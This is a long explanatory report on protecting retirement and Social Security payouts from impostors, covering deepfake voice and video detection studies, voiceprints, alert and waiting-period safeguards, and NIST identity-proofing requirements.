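In the column *Deepfaked Fiduciary*, Plein, a retirement plan adviser, argues that deepfakes could fool the employer's staff who approve 401(k) payouts. He reports no benefit theft. His two examples are the Arup fraud and a British company's loss of $243,000 in 2019, neither of which targeted a benefit plan. He describes both as real-time impersonation, but the Hong Kong police said the Arup videos were prepared in advance. He also gives no source for his claim that the use of such tactics rose by 118% in a year. A lawyer he quotes says that "we may not have seen a fiduciary breach via deepfake yet", but this is one lawyer's impression and concerns people who approve payouts, not calls to recordkeepers, health insurers or health savings accounts.

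A clone would be more useful against a recordkeeper that compares each caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, as a growing number did by 2022, according to Anderson. Otherwise the older tricks that he and Salka described to Ring work without one, and each has a fairly simple answer:

- A criminal in a member's or employer's mailbox finds an old payout request and sends it again with a different bank account. The recordkeeper should treat any change to earlier instructions as a new request and phone the member.
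- Many recordkeepers text or email a one-time code. Criminals phone the member, pretend there is a problem with the account, and get her to read the code out. Every message with a code should warn her never to tell it to someone who has called her.
- A thief has a cheque sent by courier to the member's real address, then asks the courier company to deliver it somewhere else. The recordkeeper can arrange with the courier that nobody may redirect these parcels.

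### Changing a Social Security payment by phone

Social Security pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits to about 70 million Americans. Until April 2025, a beneficiary could call the agency's national 800 number, confirm some personal details and change the bank account that received her payments during the call. The best evidence on how thieves used this process is the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025).

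The auditors looked for people whose bank details were changed by phone between October and December 2023, who then reported a missing payment and had their details changed again. They found 3,109 and checked a random sample of 200, of whom 82 had lost money through a change they had not authorised. From this they estimated that about 1,197 people had lost $2.2 million in those three months, roughly $1,850 each. By April 2025 the agency had recovered about a tenth of the money. Nineteen of the 82 had not received a replacement payment, and two of them had died.

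The auditors could not listen to any of the thieves' calls because the agency kept recordings for only 60 days at the time. Its systems also held no record of whether staff had checked the callers properly. The grade is "no synthetic media reported", but the evidence for it is weaker than usual.

Recordings still existed for October 2024, so the auditors listened to 225 calls from that month and found that staff had not followed the identity rules in 77 of them, or 34%. The agency's records showed no sign that any of the 77 beneficiaries had lost money, but theft was too rare for a sample of this size to show whether the identity questions mattered. If staff changed about 75,000 accounts a month in late 2023, as they did in October 2024, then the estimated 1,197 thefts come to about one in every 190 changes. At that rate, most likely none of the 77 calls would have come from a thief.

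A warning about a new bank account can go to the wrong person if the address on file has been changed too. On 4 October 2023, someone replaced one woman's bank account details and changed her address from Nebraska to North Carolina. The agency sent its notice of the new bank account to the North Carolina address, and a week later her $1,084 payment went to the thief.

### What "40 percent" referred to

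The Social Security Administration's *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (March 2025) announced that beneficiaries who wanted to change their bank details would have to do so online, with two-factor login, or in person at an office. The agency said it made the change because about 40% of direct deposit fraud at the agency involved a phone call.

Two weeks later Aram Moghaddassi, an engineer with DOGE, the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, claimed instead on Fox News that 40% of the calls came from fraudsters (also quoted in Fortune, 2025). Musk and Vice President JD Vance repeated the claim. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) explains the mix-up. Even if 40% of thefts involve a phone call, thieves may still make only a tiny share of calls. The inspector general's figures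 suggest that about 0.5% of changes made by phone were fraudulent, perhaps somewhat more, because the auditors counted only people who had reported a missing payment.

The agency also began to screen phone calls from people making new benefit claims. Government Executive reported that an internal document listed two of more than 110,000 claims, about 0.002%, as probably fraudulent. Fortune took the figure from the same reporting, so both accounts rest on one document. The 0.002% covers new claims, while the claimed 40% was about changes of bank account, though the two are sometimes compared. Employees told reporters that the agency regards these as separate problems.

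*SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports the Social Security Administration's own figures on phone requests to change bank details. Between 29 March and 26 April 2025, more than 20,000 Social Security numbers failed a security check after such a request. Up to 72% of those people did not try again, which a spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate. The agency put its savings at $19.9 million.

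It is unclear how many of the 20,000 people who did not try again were thieves. Thieves succeeded about 400 times a month in late 2023, so if most of the 20,000 were thieves, either most thieves had failed before the new checks or their number had grown enormously. Many may instead have been genuine beneficiaries who gave up. The savings come to about $1,400 per person, close to one monthly payment, so the agency may have counted all of them as thieves.

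### What the new checks cost claimants

The screening of new claims included a three-day hold, which slowed retirement claim processing by 25%. The agency dropped the hold in May 2025. A hold on new claims makes every honest claimant wait three more days for money. If the agency instead delayed bank account changes, it could keep paying the old account in the meantime, and most people would lose nothing.

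The Social Security Administration soon let beneficiaries change their bank account by phone instead of visiting an office, using a one-time code from their online account. In July 2025 it planned to require the code for more phone services, such as ordering a tax form, and estimated that this would send 3.4 million more people to its offices. It then said the code would be optional for those services, according to Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025). Beneficiaries still needed the code to change a bank account by phone in September 2025.

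That month the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank, objected to the rule in a letter to the agency, citing the agency's estimate of 1.9 million extra office visits a year. According to the letter, about four in ten Americans over 65 have no smartphone and about one in ten never use the internet. Around six million older people don't drive, and a similar number live more than 45 miles round trip from their office. The agency estimated that getting and using the code takes eight minutes. The think tank considers this far too low, partly because someone without an online account has to hang up, create one and call again.

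Kathleen Romig, who works at the think tank, says in PBS's *Trump administration’s Social Security changes could limit access to benefits for millions* that people who change their bank details online are promised that the change will be processed in one business day. Those who need an appointment wait more than a month on average. Someone whose old bank account has just closed may therefore miss a payment because of a rule meant to protect payments.

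At the late-2023 rate, thieves used the phone line to steal almost $9 million a year from about 4,800 people. If the new rule stopped all of these thefts and caused 1.9 million visits, there would be about 400 visits for each theft prevented. The real number of visits may be lower, because the agency's estimate assumes 3.8 million callers a year. Staff on the 800 number changed accounts for only about 900,000 people a year at the October 2024 rate. If half of those people went to an office, there would still be nearly 100 visits for each theft prevented. The think tank adds that more than half of direct deposit fraud already happened online or in person, the two routes that callers must now use.

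The case for the rule is stronger than it looks from these sums, because thefts by phone may have increased since 2023 and a missed payment can be a disaster for someone who lives on $1,100 a month. The inspector general expects the rule to reduce the risk. But for people who can't use the code, the agency could instead call back on a number that has been on file for months, mail a notice to the old address, and delay the change until the payment after next.

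### Alerts to the old contact details

Recordkeepers can protect a payout with alerts, a waiting period, a lock, a callback and a review of large withdrawals. Alerts matter most, because the others work better when the real owner knows something is happening. Whenever an address, phone number, email address, PIN or bank account changes, the recordkeeper should tell the member through every contact detail on file before the change.

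Alight had Disberry's mobile number and email address in January 2020, but the only notice of payment that McMahon mentions went to Las Vegas. A text saying "we have posted you a new PIN" would have given her a reason to ask where it was. A message to the old phone number and email address on 24 February would have given her 25 days to act before the cheque went out.

Two channels are important because thieves often control one of them. In Disberry's case the thief allegedly controlled the post, and in many others the thief controls the member's email. If a letter comes back or a text fails, the recordkeeper should call the member before processing anything. Recordkeepers also need the same confidential route as payroll offices for members who have left a violent partner.

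### A waiting period that staff cannot skip

The recordkeepers in Salka's study block payouts for 7 to 30 days after certain account changes. In PLANSPONSOR's *How to Talk to Participants About Cybersecurity*, Julie Doran Stewart of the Sentinel Group, a retirement services company, recommends such a "cooling-off period" after any change to contact details.

The event that starts a hold matters more than the hold's length. In the Disberry case, a seven-day hold from the change of phone number and email address would have ended on 2 March, long before the thief asked for the money. A 30-day hold from the same date would have lasted until 25 March and stopped the cheque. A seven-day hold that restarted with each change would also have stopped it, because the thief changed the postal address on the day of the request. The simplest rule is to count from the latest change to any contact detail,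 PIN or bank account.

The software should enforce the rule. The call centre worker who spoke to the thief on 17 March arranged the cheque during the call. If the system had not let her schedule one before 31 March, two weeks after the change of address, it wouldn't have mattered whether she remembered the rule or how persuasive the caller was. A supervisor should have to speak to the member on the old phone number before overriding the hold.

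A thief can wait out this hold too, but a longer hold gives the member more time to read the alert sent to her old phone.

### A lock the member can set

Many members know they won't need the money for years. Disberry planned to leave hers for another 13 years. An account lock would let them tell the recordkeeper to refuse every payout until they lift it.

Social Security has offered something similar since 2012. A beneficiary can ask for a "fraud block", which stops anyone from changing the bank account online or through a bank. The agency's own staff can still change it, but they see an alert saying that the beneficiary should come to an office. One man got a block after a thief took his $1,343 payment in November 2023. Someone changed his account again in May 2024 despite the alert, and his next payment of $1,386 was also lost. The inspector general doesn't explain how the change was made.

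A recordkeeper's lock should therefore block the call centre's screen as well as the website. Lifting it should take at least as much proof as a payout, plus an alert and a wait of perhaps 30 days. Otherwise a thief with the PIN can switch it off. The main drawback is that a member may fall ill and need the money while the lock is on, so she should name someone in advance who can start the process of lifting it. Members can ask their recordkeeper whether it offers a lock. Some that don't will still freeze an account when a member reports identity theft.

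### Callback and review of full withdrawals

The recordkeeper should call the member before releasing money to a new destination, using the oldest number that still works, and ask an open question such as "Have you asked us for anything recently?" Some recordkeepers already call members after certain online requests. In Disberry's case, the number on file at the time of the payout belonged to the thief, so the system must keep old numbers and show the call centre when each one changed.

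The plan should also use a lookup service to confirm who owns the receiving bank account. If it pays by cheque, posting the cheque to an address that has been on file for years is safer than posting it to a new one. A thief could still steal it from the mail, so the callback remains necessary.

Someone who has not spoken to the caller should review full withdrawals. The reviewer needs a single page listing every change, failed login and rejected call on the account in the last 90 days. Recordkeepers told Salka that most investigations of suspicious activity involve genuine members, so the reviewer should start with a polite phone call rather than freeze the account immediately.

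These reviews would cost roughly $4,900 a year for a plan the size of Colgate-Palmolive's, which had 7,373 members in 2020. This assumes that 5% of members, or about 370 people, withdraw everything in a year and that each case takes 20 minutes, including the callback, for a total of 123 hours at $40 an hour. The amount stolen from Disberry would cover about 150 years of reviews. The 5% and the 20 minutes are assumptions, but even if both were several times too low, a year of reviews would still cost less than one theft of that size.

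The employer's approval is a weaker check, but an HR clerk could still help by looking in the staff file for an old personal email address. A thief who has changed the recordkeeper's data won't have changed that file.

### Members who are abroad, ill or without a smartphone

All of these checks depend on the member being able to answer a call, read a message or receive a letter. Some members can't, and a recordkeeper without a plan for them will eventually refuse a legitimate request or make an exception for a thief.

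For a member abroad, mail may be slow or unsafe, and a call during American office hours may come in the middle of the night. She should be able to book a callback at a time that suits her. A mailed PIN should reset the account only if she also confirms the request through her old phone or email address. If she has lost both, she could show her passport in person at a local office of the employer or to a notary the recordkeeper has chosen.

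A seriously ill member may need money within days. The waiting period is bearable if it applies only to new destinations, because the recordkeeper can still call her back and then pay the bank account that has been on file for years. If she has just changed banks, the recordkeeper can confirm the new account with her, release enough for a month's expenses, and hold the rest. With a health savings account, which holds untaxed money for medical costs, it can pay the hospital directly during the hold on her new bank account.

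Older members may lose the ability to judge who is calling. Sastry Durvasula, an executive at the recordkeeper TIAA, recommends using "trusted contacts", people the member has chosen in advance. The recordkeeper could call one of them when a request looks odd. The contact should be able to delay a payout but never to release one, because the thief is sometimes a friend or relative. The recordkeeper should check a power of attorney when the member signs it, not during an urgent call from someone who claims to hold it.

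People without a smartphone are the easiest to accommodate, because a callback works on a landline and alerts can go by post and automated voice message. People who stay offline for safety are taking a risk, however. Stewart warns that members who never log in are more exposed to thieves. Plans also now enrol many employees automatically, so some may not know they have an account to check. A recordkeeper could register new members by phone when they join, while the employer can still confirm who they are, and block online access until they ask for it.

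## Judging a voice or face on a live call

A payroll clerk or call-centre worker can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one by ear. Fake faces on video are somewhat easier to spot. Detection software does better than people on some recordings and worse on others. Listening, watching and using software can't show that a caller is genuine, but each can give staff a reason to check further.

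### Listening to a voice

A clerk who knows an employee will notice whether a caller sounds like her, but a voice clone usually does. Barrington and colleagues showed this by playing listeners pairs of clips. They did not tell the listeners that any voice might be artificial, and a clerk gets no such warning either. About 27% of the listeners accepted every clone they heard as the real speaker.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and a newer commercial cloning service. Listeners heard two clips, usually of people they didn't recognise, and said whether the speaker was the same.

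| What the listener heard | Answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
| Two separate real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 26% |

The clones fooled fewer listeners than in the earlier experiment, but these listeners also rejected more genuine voices, so they accepted clones only ten points less often than real speakers. People's voices vary from day to day, and a clerk who compares a caller with her memory of a colleague has to allow for that.

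Knowing a speaker well may not be enough to detect a clone of their voice. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 listening studies. In one, participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people who know a speaker are better at matching different recordings of that person. This tolerance for variation helps with genuine calls, but it could also lead a colleague to excuse a clone's oddities, as may have happened at Fideuram.

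In other experiments, people judge directly whether a voice is human or AI-generated. The largest, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 answers from 1,768 people playing an online game. The clips came from 138 speech systems.

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes caught | Real voices recognised as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
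| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, first test | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| The same, repeat | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

Müller and Choong's 71% figure includes many older systems whose voices are easy to recognize as fake. For commercial services, which a criminal could subscribe to, the figure was 61%.

Müller and Choong's main result is that players recognised only 64% of the real voices in 2026, down from 73% in a similar game in 2021. Players' ability to catch fakes has hardly changed since the 2021 game, when they caught 73%. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of all recordings. Some of the real clips came from collections released after 2021, so harder recordings may explain part of the drop.

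The study of "hyperrealistic" voices supports the suspicion explanation. Two groups of listeners judged the same 40 real recordings mixed with AI voices. Listeners who heard generic AI voices called the real recordings human 81% of the time, compared with 62% for those who heard clones. A company that warns its staff about clones may therefore make them doubt honest callers, such as an employee phoning about missing wages.

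Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, simulated a real fraud more closely by using the opening lines of scam calls as scripts. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The experiment used only two human speakers and two stock AI voices, so the exact figure may depend on those voices. The listeners said they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts had the same "um"s and pauses for the human and AI voices.

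### Does training help?

Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip. They scored 67% in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds scored 71%. Scores stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of this small improvement may come from weaker players quitting. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped listeners only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but not the accuracy of their answers.

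A call-centre worker has less chance to learn than these volunteers, because she seldom finds out whether a caller was genuine. Being good at spotting fake faces may not help her with voices either. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that skill at spotting one kind of fake does not transfer to the other. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) describes a software vendor's survey of 85 people at American financial institutions, of whom only 8% were highly confident that their employees could identify AI-generated scams.

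### Looking at a face

People do better with video, at least when they can watch a recording without holding a conversation. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 200 people with 95 software detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. Half the people judged clips from YouTube, and the other half judged home videos volunteers recorded on their own devices. Half the clips in each set were fake.

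| Who judged | YouTube clips | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74% right | 78% right |
| One detector, on average | 61% | 54% |
| Several people's ratings combined | 89% | 93% |

Each video's combined rating came from only about six people. A call centre can't put six people on every call, but a security team with a recording could ask several colleagues to judge it separately and combine their answers. When the combined ratings were badly wrong, the video was usually a deepfake that people had judged to be real.

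With the YouTube clips, people were right about 67% of the time when the face was small and 87% when it was large. This suggests showing the caller full screen on video calls instead of as one tile among many. People's confidence in their own ability before the test did not predict how well they did.

Newer fakes are harder to spot. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, showed 271 people silent five-second clips and averaged the ratings for each video. Going by these averages, the viewers caught 75% of the fakes from a face-swap program but just under half of those from four of the most advanced video generators. One person would probably catch fewer. The viewers almost never called a real video fake.

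Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each. According to the University of Florida (2026), where the researchers work, people did no better than chance at telling real photos from fake ones, while software was up to 97% accurate. With videos, people were right about two-thirds of the time and the software was at chance. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a product that scores well on photos also works on video calls.

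### How a voiceprint works

Some call centres use software to compare the caller's voice with a stored record of the customer's, called a voiceprint.

1. **Enrolment.** The customer speaks for a while, usually on a call. The software turns the recording into a long list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds.
2. **Comparison.** On a later call, the software makes a new list from the caller's speech and calculates a similarity score. A common method treats the two lists as directions in space and measures the angle between them. The smaller the angle, the higher the score.
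3. **Decision.** The firm sets a threshold. If the score is above it, the system accepts the caller as the customer. If it is below, the caller has to prove her identity in another way.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false accept lets in somebody else, and a false reject turns away the real customer, perhaps because she has a cold or a bad line. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts and increases false rejects. Researchers often compare systems by their equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where the two error rates match. Several of the models that Tang and Groh tested have an equal error rate below 2%. At 2%, a system would turn away 20 of every 1,000 genuine callers and accept 20 of every 1,000 impostors.

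But these impostors are other people speaking in their own voices, so the figure is weak evidence about clones, which are built to get a high score. Tang and Groh, who did not test any bank, argue that a bank's system trained only on who made each recording would probably accept clones of a customer, even some that a human listener would hear as a different person.

In 2023 Joseph Cox wrote in Vice that he had used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. His success shows that this was possible, but not how often it would work, and banks have since had more than three years to respond.

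Voice enrolment is another weak point because many retirement savers never call, so the first person to enrol a voice on an account could be a thief who has answered the security questions. The system would then recognise the thief and might reject the owner. A recordkeeper should enrol a voice only after calling back a number that has long been on file. It should then send an alert and impose a waiting period before any payout, as it should for a new address.

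### The retirement firms and their reply

PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* names TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower as retirement firms that use voice tools. PLANSPONSOR's *Cognitive Decline and Financial Fraud* explains how three of these tools work. Fidelity's system checks the caller's voice during the first seconds of an ordinary conversation, so security questions aren't needed. Schwab asks callers to say a fixed phrase. Empower uses a vendor's software that analyses the voice, the accent, the background noise and the signal from the caller's device. It can also detect a known fraudster's voice, or one voice calling about several accounts.

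TIAA, which has used voiceprints since 2016, told PLANADVISER that it keeps updating them to deal with AI-generated voices and that trained staff also monitor calls for unusual activity. It gave no figures, and none of the five firms appears to have published how often a cloned voice gets past its system, so customers can't check how well the protection works.

The extra checks are reasonable in principle. A device check doesn't depend on how the caller sounds, so a perfect voice clone on an unfamiliar phone could still look suspicious. But honest customers also buy new phones, and a thief who changes his voice for each call won't match a list of known fraudsters. A matching voice should not replace every other check. If it had done so for Paula Disberry's account, a clone might have got through on the calls that failed.

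### Why detectors do worse on real calls

A synthetic speech detector estimates whether a machine produced a voice, while a voiceprint is used to check whose voice it is. Developers train the detector on many real and fake recordings until it picks up traces that speech software leaves behind. Video detectors work in a similar way and may look for blurred edges around a swapped face, odd skin texture or unnatural movement.

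Automated detection works well when the fakes resemble the detector's training examples. The detector that Müller and Choong ran beside their human players was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only about 84% of the time on two newer families of speech generator, one of which uses the technique behind many current voice cloners. The paper does not report how far the detector's training material overlapped with the test clips, so 94.5% may be optimistic for an unfamiliar generator. Müller also works for a company that sells synthetic speech.

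Fakes in public test collections can also be easier to detect than those in real life. Müller and Choong's players caught 86% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a standard research collection, compared with 61% of those from commercial services. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* cites Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, as evidence that detectors do worse on material unlike their training data.

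Phone lines make fake voices harder still to detect. PLANSPONSOR describes tools that look for differences between real and fake voices at high frequencies. A traditional phone line removes almost everything above about 3.4 kilohertz, well within the range of human speech, so much of this evidence never reaches the call centre. Compression and noise reduction also alter genuine voices and may make them look artificial. Internet calls often keep more of the sound. An employer should therefore ask a vendor for results on the employer's own recorded calls, including ones from mobile phones in noisy places.

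Video detectors vary even more. Researchers often report AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One research detector scored 0.78 on clips from one face-swap program in Hasan and colleagues' test, and 0.91 against the same program in the live webcam sessions of *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. The best detector overall in Hasan and colleagues' test averaged only 0.72.

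Postiglione and colleagues began their work after a judge asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. The team's detectors failed on it, possibly because the camera moved, the face was small, and the axe sometimes hid it. Most payroll video calls are steadier. The team also trained its detectors on existing public collections, so a frequently updated commercial product might do better, but a buyer needs independent evidence of that.

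### When most callers are honest

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose a call centre receives 12,700 calls, of which 100 come from impostors using synthetic voices. The detector catches 90% of the impostors and wrongly flags 2% of honest callers. It flags 90 impostors and 252 honest callers, so only about one in four flagged callers is an impostor.

Suppose there are still 100 impostors, but only 10 use synthetic voices and the other 90 speak in their own voices, as impostors have in most known cases. The detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

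| Calls checked | Synthetic voices among them | Caught | Real voices flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,700 | 100 | 90 | 252 | about 1 in 4 |
| 12,700 | 10 | 9 | 254 | about 1 in 29 |
| 800 requests for a new PIN or new contact details | 40 | 36 | 15 | about 7 in 10 |

The last row assumes that impostors concentrate on a few kinds of request, as the thief in the Disberry case did. The detector is no more accurate on these requests, but its warnings are far more likely to be correct because a larger share of the callers are impostors. A call centre that can't follow up every warning should start with these requests.

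All these rates are illustrative. The rate of one fraudulent call in 127 comes from a company that sells fraud protection and so has a commercial interest. It is not far from the rate of about one in 190 for changes to Social Security bank details made by phone in late 2023, but a small employer's payroll line may get no fraudulent calls for years.

The same calculation shows why listening is a poor way for a clerk to detect synthetic voices. If she performed like Müller and Choong's players, she would catch 71 of the 100 synthetic voices but also suspect more than 4,500 honest callers, so about one suspicion in 65 would be right. The players knew that about half the clips were fake, so a real clerk would doubt far fewer callers and miss more of the synthetic voices.

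The absence of a flag can also mislead staff. Before any check, one caller in 127 is an impostor. If only 10 of the 100 impostors use synthetic voices, about one in 140 of the callers the detector doesn't flag is still an impostor. The message "no synthetic speech detected" therefore gives a worker almost no information about whether to trust the caller, and no one should skip a check because of it.

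### Asking the caller to turn their head

Popular advice is for staff to make a video caller do something that a fake can't copy, such as turning sideways or passing a hand in front of the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested such requests in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two face-swap programs in the other 72. Software judged the pictures, so the results don't show what a clerk would notice.

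The detector's AUC was 0.88 while the volunteers held still and rose to 0.99 when averaged over a series of about six random actions. No single action accounts for this rise. Turning or leaning the head raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.93 against one program and from 0.91 to 0.94 against the other, but with six volunteers either gain could be due to chance. Covering part of the face lowered the AUC against the second program from 0.91 to 0.84, perhaps because that program can handle objects in front of the face.

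The clerk has good reason to stop if the face visibly tears or slips when the caller turns, but she can't conclude much if it looks normal. The complete system, which combined the actions with automatic checks, let through 2 of the 72 fakes and turned away 4 of the 36 real people. Turning away one real person in nine would be a heavy burden for a payroll office unless those people had another easy way to prove their identity.

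Fake callers also took longer to complete each action, typically 3.6 to 4 seconds compared with 3.1 for real ones. Software may be able to use that difference, but a clerk is unlikely to notice a half-second delay, and a slow connection would look the same.

The usual advice for checking a voice is to ask an unexpected question. PLANSPONSOR says that deepfakes struggle to answer such questions in real time. This is true of recordings and partly true of typed replies converted to speech, but not of live voice conversion, which *Expose Your Disguise* says can now run with a delay of less than a tenth of a second. Against live conversion, the question tests only what the criminal knows, as it did at Ferrari.

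A third idea is to have callers perform vocal tasks that are hard to fake. In *PITCH* (2024), the ten best tasks raised a detector's AUC from 0.56 on ordinary speech to 0.89, and people helped by the software were right 79% of the time. Speech generators have improved since then, so the gain may be smaller. Many retired callers would also find the request strange, and some could not perform the tasks.

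### What to do with a flag

When the software flags a call or the worker doubts the voice, the worker should call the member back before changing anything, without mentioning the suspicion. If the real member confirms the request, the worker carries on as usual.

In the first example above, the detector would flag 342 calls. Callbacks at six minutes each would take about 34 hours, compared with 1,270 hours for calling back everyone. Because a false alarm only briefly delays an honest caller, the firm can set the detector to be fairly sensitive. If a flag froze the account instead, the same setting would lock out 252 honest customers, some of whom may need their money that week.

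A detector's flag should never decide the case, partly because some honest callers have synthetic voices. People who have lost their speech can use devices that talk in a clone of their former voice, and a perfect detector would flag them on every call. Once the firm has confirmed that a caller uses such a device, it can note this on the account so that staff don't treat the voice itself as suspicious. The caller still needs the same callback as anyone else before a payout, since a thief could claim to use such a device.

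Staff should call back about any payout to a new bank account, whether or not a detector flags the call, so the detector adds little there. It is more useful on calls that seem routine, such as a request for a new PIN, which nobody would otherwise check.

The firm should record what each callback finds. After a few months, it can replace the illustrative rates with its own count of how many flags were right, and see which honest callers the software keeps flagging. It should compare that count with the frauds discovered later that the software did not flag, because these are the only evidence of what it misses.

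## Proving identity with documents and selfies

A callback is only as reliable as the phone number on file, so someone first has to establish whose number it is. Banks and government agencies often do this through remote identity proofing. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether she is the person on the document. An employer or recordkeeper can use the same kind of service when someone first registers or has lost every device she could log in with.

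The main American standard for proving identity is Special Publication 800-63-4 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) released this version, the first major revision since 2017, on 1 August 2025. Federal agencies have to follow it, and private companies can require it in contracts with the firms that check identities for them.

### Six steps from a name to a login

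NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide proofing into resolution (working out which person the applicant claims to be), validation (checking that the documents and details are real) and verification (checking that they belong to the applicant). Enrolment follows. With a selfie, this becomes six steps:

| Step | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Collect name, birth date, address and a government number | incomplete or duplicate applications | anyone with stolen details |
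| Check the document | crude forgeries, altered documents | good forgeries, stolen genuine documents |
| Match the details to official or credit records | invented details | stolen details, a false person with real records |
| Compare the selfie with the document's photo | a stranger using a stolen document | a forged document with the criminal's own photo, a lookalike, a good face swap |
| Check that the face is live | a photo, screen or mask | injected video, a real person under pressure |
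| Bind the result to a login device | someone else stepping in after the checks | a device that the help desk adds later |

An impostor may forge a licence that combines the victim's details with his own photo. He passes the face comparison and the liveness check because his face matches the document and he really is in front of the camera. Only the document check, or a comparison with the photo in the licensing office's records, can catch him. Another impostor may steal the victim's real licence, which passes the document check and matches every record. The service then depends on the face comparison to catch him, and on the liveness and device checks if he uses a mask or a face swap. A product with an excellent face-matching score may therefore do nothing to stop a forger.

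### What NIST requires at each level

NIST sets three identity assurance levels. The requirements depend on the strength of the documents, which NIST grades as fair, strong or superior. A record from a bank or mobile phone company can be fair evidence. Strong evidence needs a photo or other biometric and an issuer that follows written procedures under outside oversight, as with a driver's licence. Superior evidence also carries a digital signature from the issuer, as a passport with a chip does. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* set out the rest:

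| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | online or in person | online or in person | in person, or at the service's own kiosk with staff watching by video |
| Evidence | one piece, which may be only fair | one fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | same as level 2 |
| Proof that the evidence is the applicant's | for one piece | for every piece if done remotely | for the strongest piece |
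| Face or other biometric sample on file | optional | optional | required |
| First login device | can be enrolled remotely | can be enrolled remotely | staff enrol it or hand it over in person |

Level 2 does not require a selfie. A service can instead mail a code to an address it has confirmed with an official source, have a trained employee compare the applicant with her photo, or accept a secure login to a digital account she already has. NIST advises services to offer more than one of these methods. It warns that relatives can intercept a mailed code and that criminals can have mail forwarded. Paula Disberry alleges that something similar happened to her PIN.

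Security questions about personal facts can't verify identity at any level. A service may still use them as one of several fraud signals.

After identity proofing at level 2 or 3, the service must notify the person named in the application at a confirmed postal address or phone number and explain how to object if she never applied. Email alone is enough only at level 1. This notice reaches the real person even when every earlier check has failed, provided that the criminal did not supply the address.

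A recordkeeper that pays out life savings should probably aim for level 2. An employer who already meets new staff in person can come close to level 3 at little extra cost by checking their documents and enrolling their first security key at the same appointment.

### Documents, chips and records

Document-checking software looks for the correct layout, security features and signs of tampering. NIST allows it to accept up to one in ten forgeries and reject up to one in ten genuine documents, and many products do worse. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, using documents from Maryland and California and forgeries obtained with help from its investigators.

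According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only two of the seven products accepted few enough forgeries to meet DHS's minimum standard, and one of those two accepted almost 5.7% of forgeries. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. One product did well on both measures, but a buyer can't assume that a typical product will.

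Criminals can use a digital forgery instead of a physical one. Biometric Update's *US, Bangladesh authorities shut down online network of fake ID shops* reports that the US Department of Justice seized websites that sold digital versions of fake passports, Montana driver's licences and Social Security cards. NIST requires services to photograph the document live and check that it is physically present, so that an applicant can't just upload a picture.

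A passport chip gives much stronger evidence than a picture of the passport. It contains the holder's photo and details, digitally signed by the issuing country. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how a phone app can read this data and check the signature. If a forger changes the photo or the name, the signature no longer matches, so the software doesn't need to judge a hologram from a blurry picture.

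The chip doesn't identify the person holding the passport, so a thief with a stolen passport would pass the chip check. NIST therefore requires a separate check, such as a face comparison, that the passport belongs to the applicant, even though it treats a chip passport as superior evidence. Chip reading also helps only people who have such a passport and a phone that can read it.

For the record match, NIST requires the service to check the applicant's main details against an official source, such as a motor vehicle department, or a regulated company that gets its data from such sources. The service must also check death records. These checks stop a forger who makes up a licence holder, but not one who copies a real person's details. NIST allows, but does not require, services to compare the selfie with the photo in the issuer's records as well as the one on the document. Where an issuer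 offers this, it is probably the best defence against a forged licence with the criminal's photo on it.

### Comparing two faces

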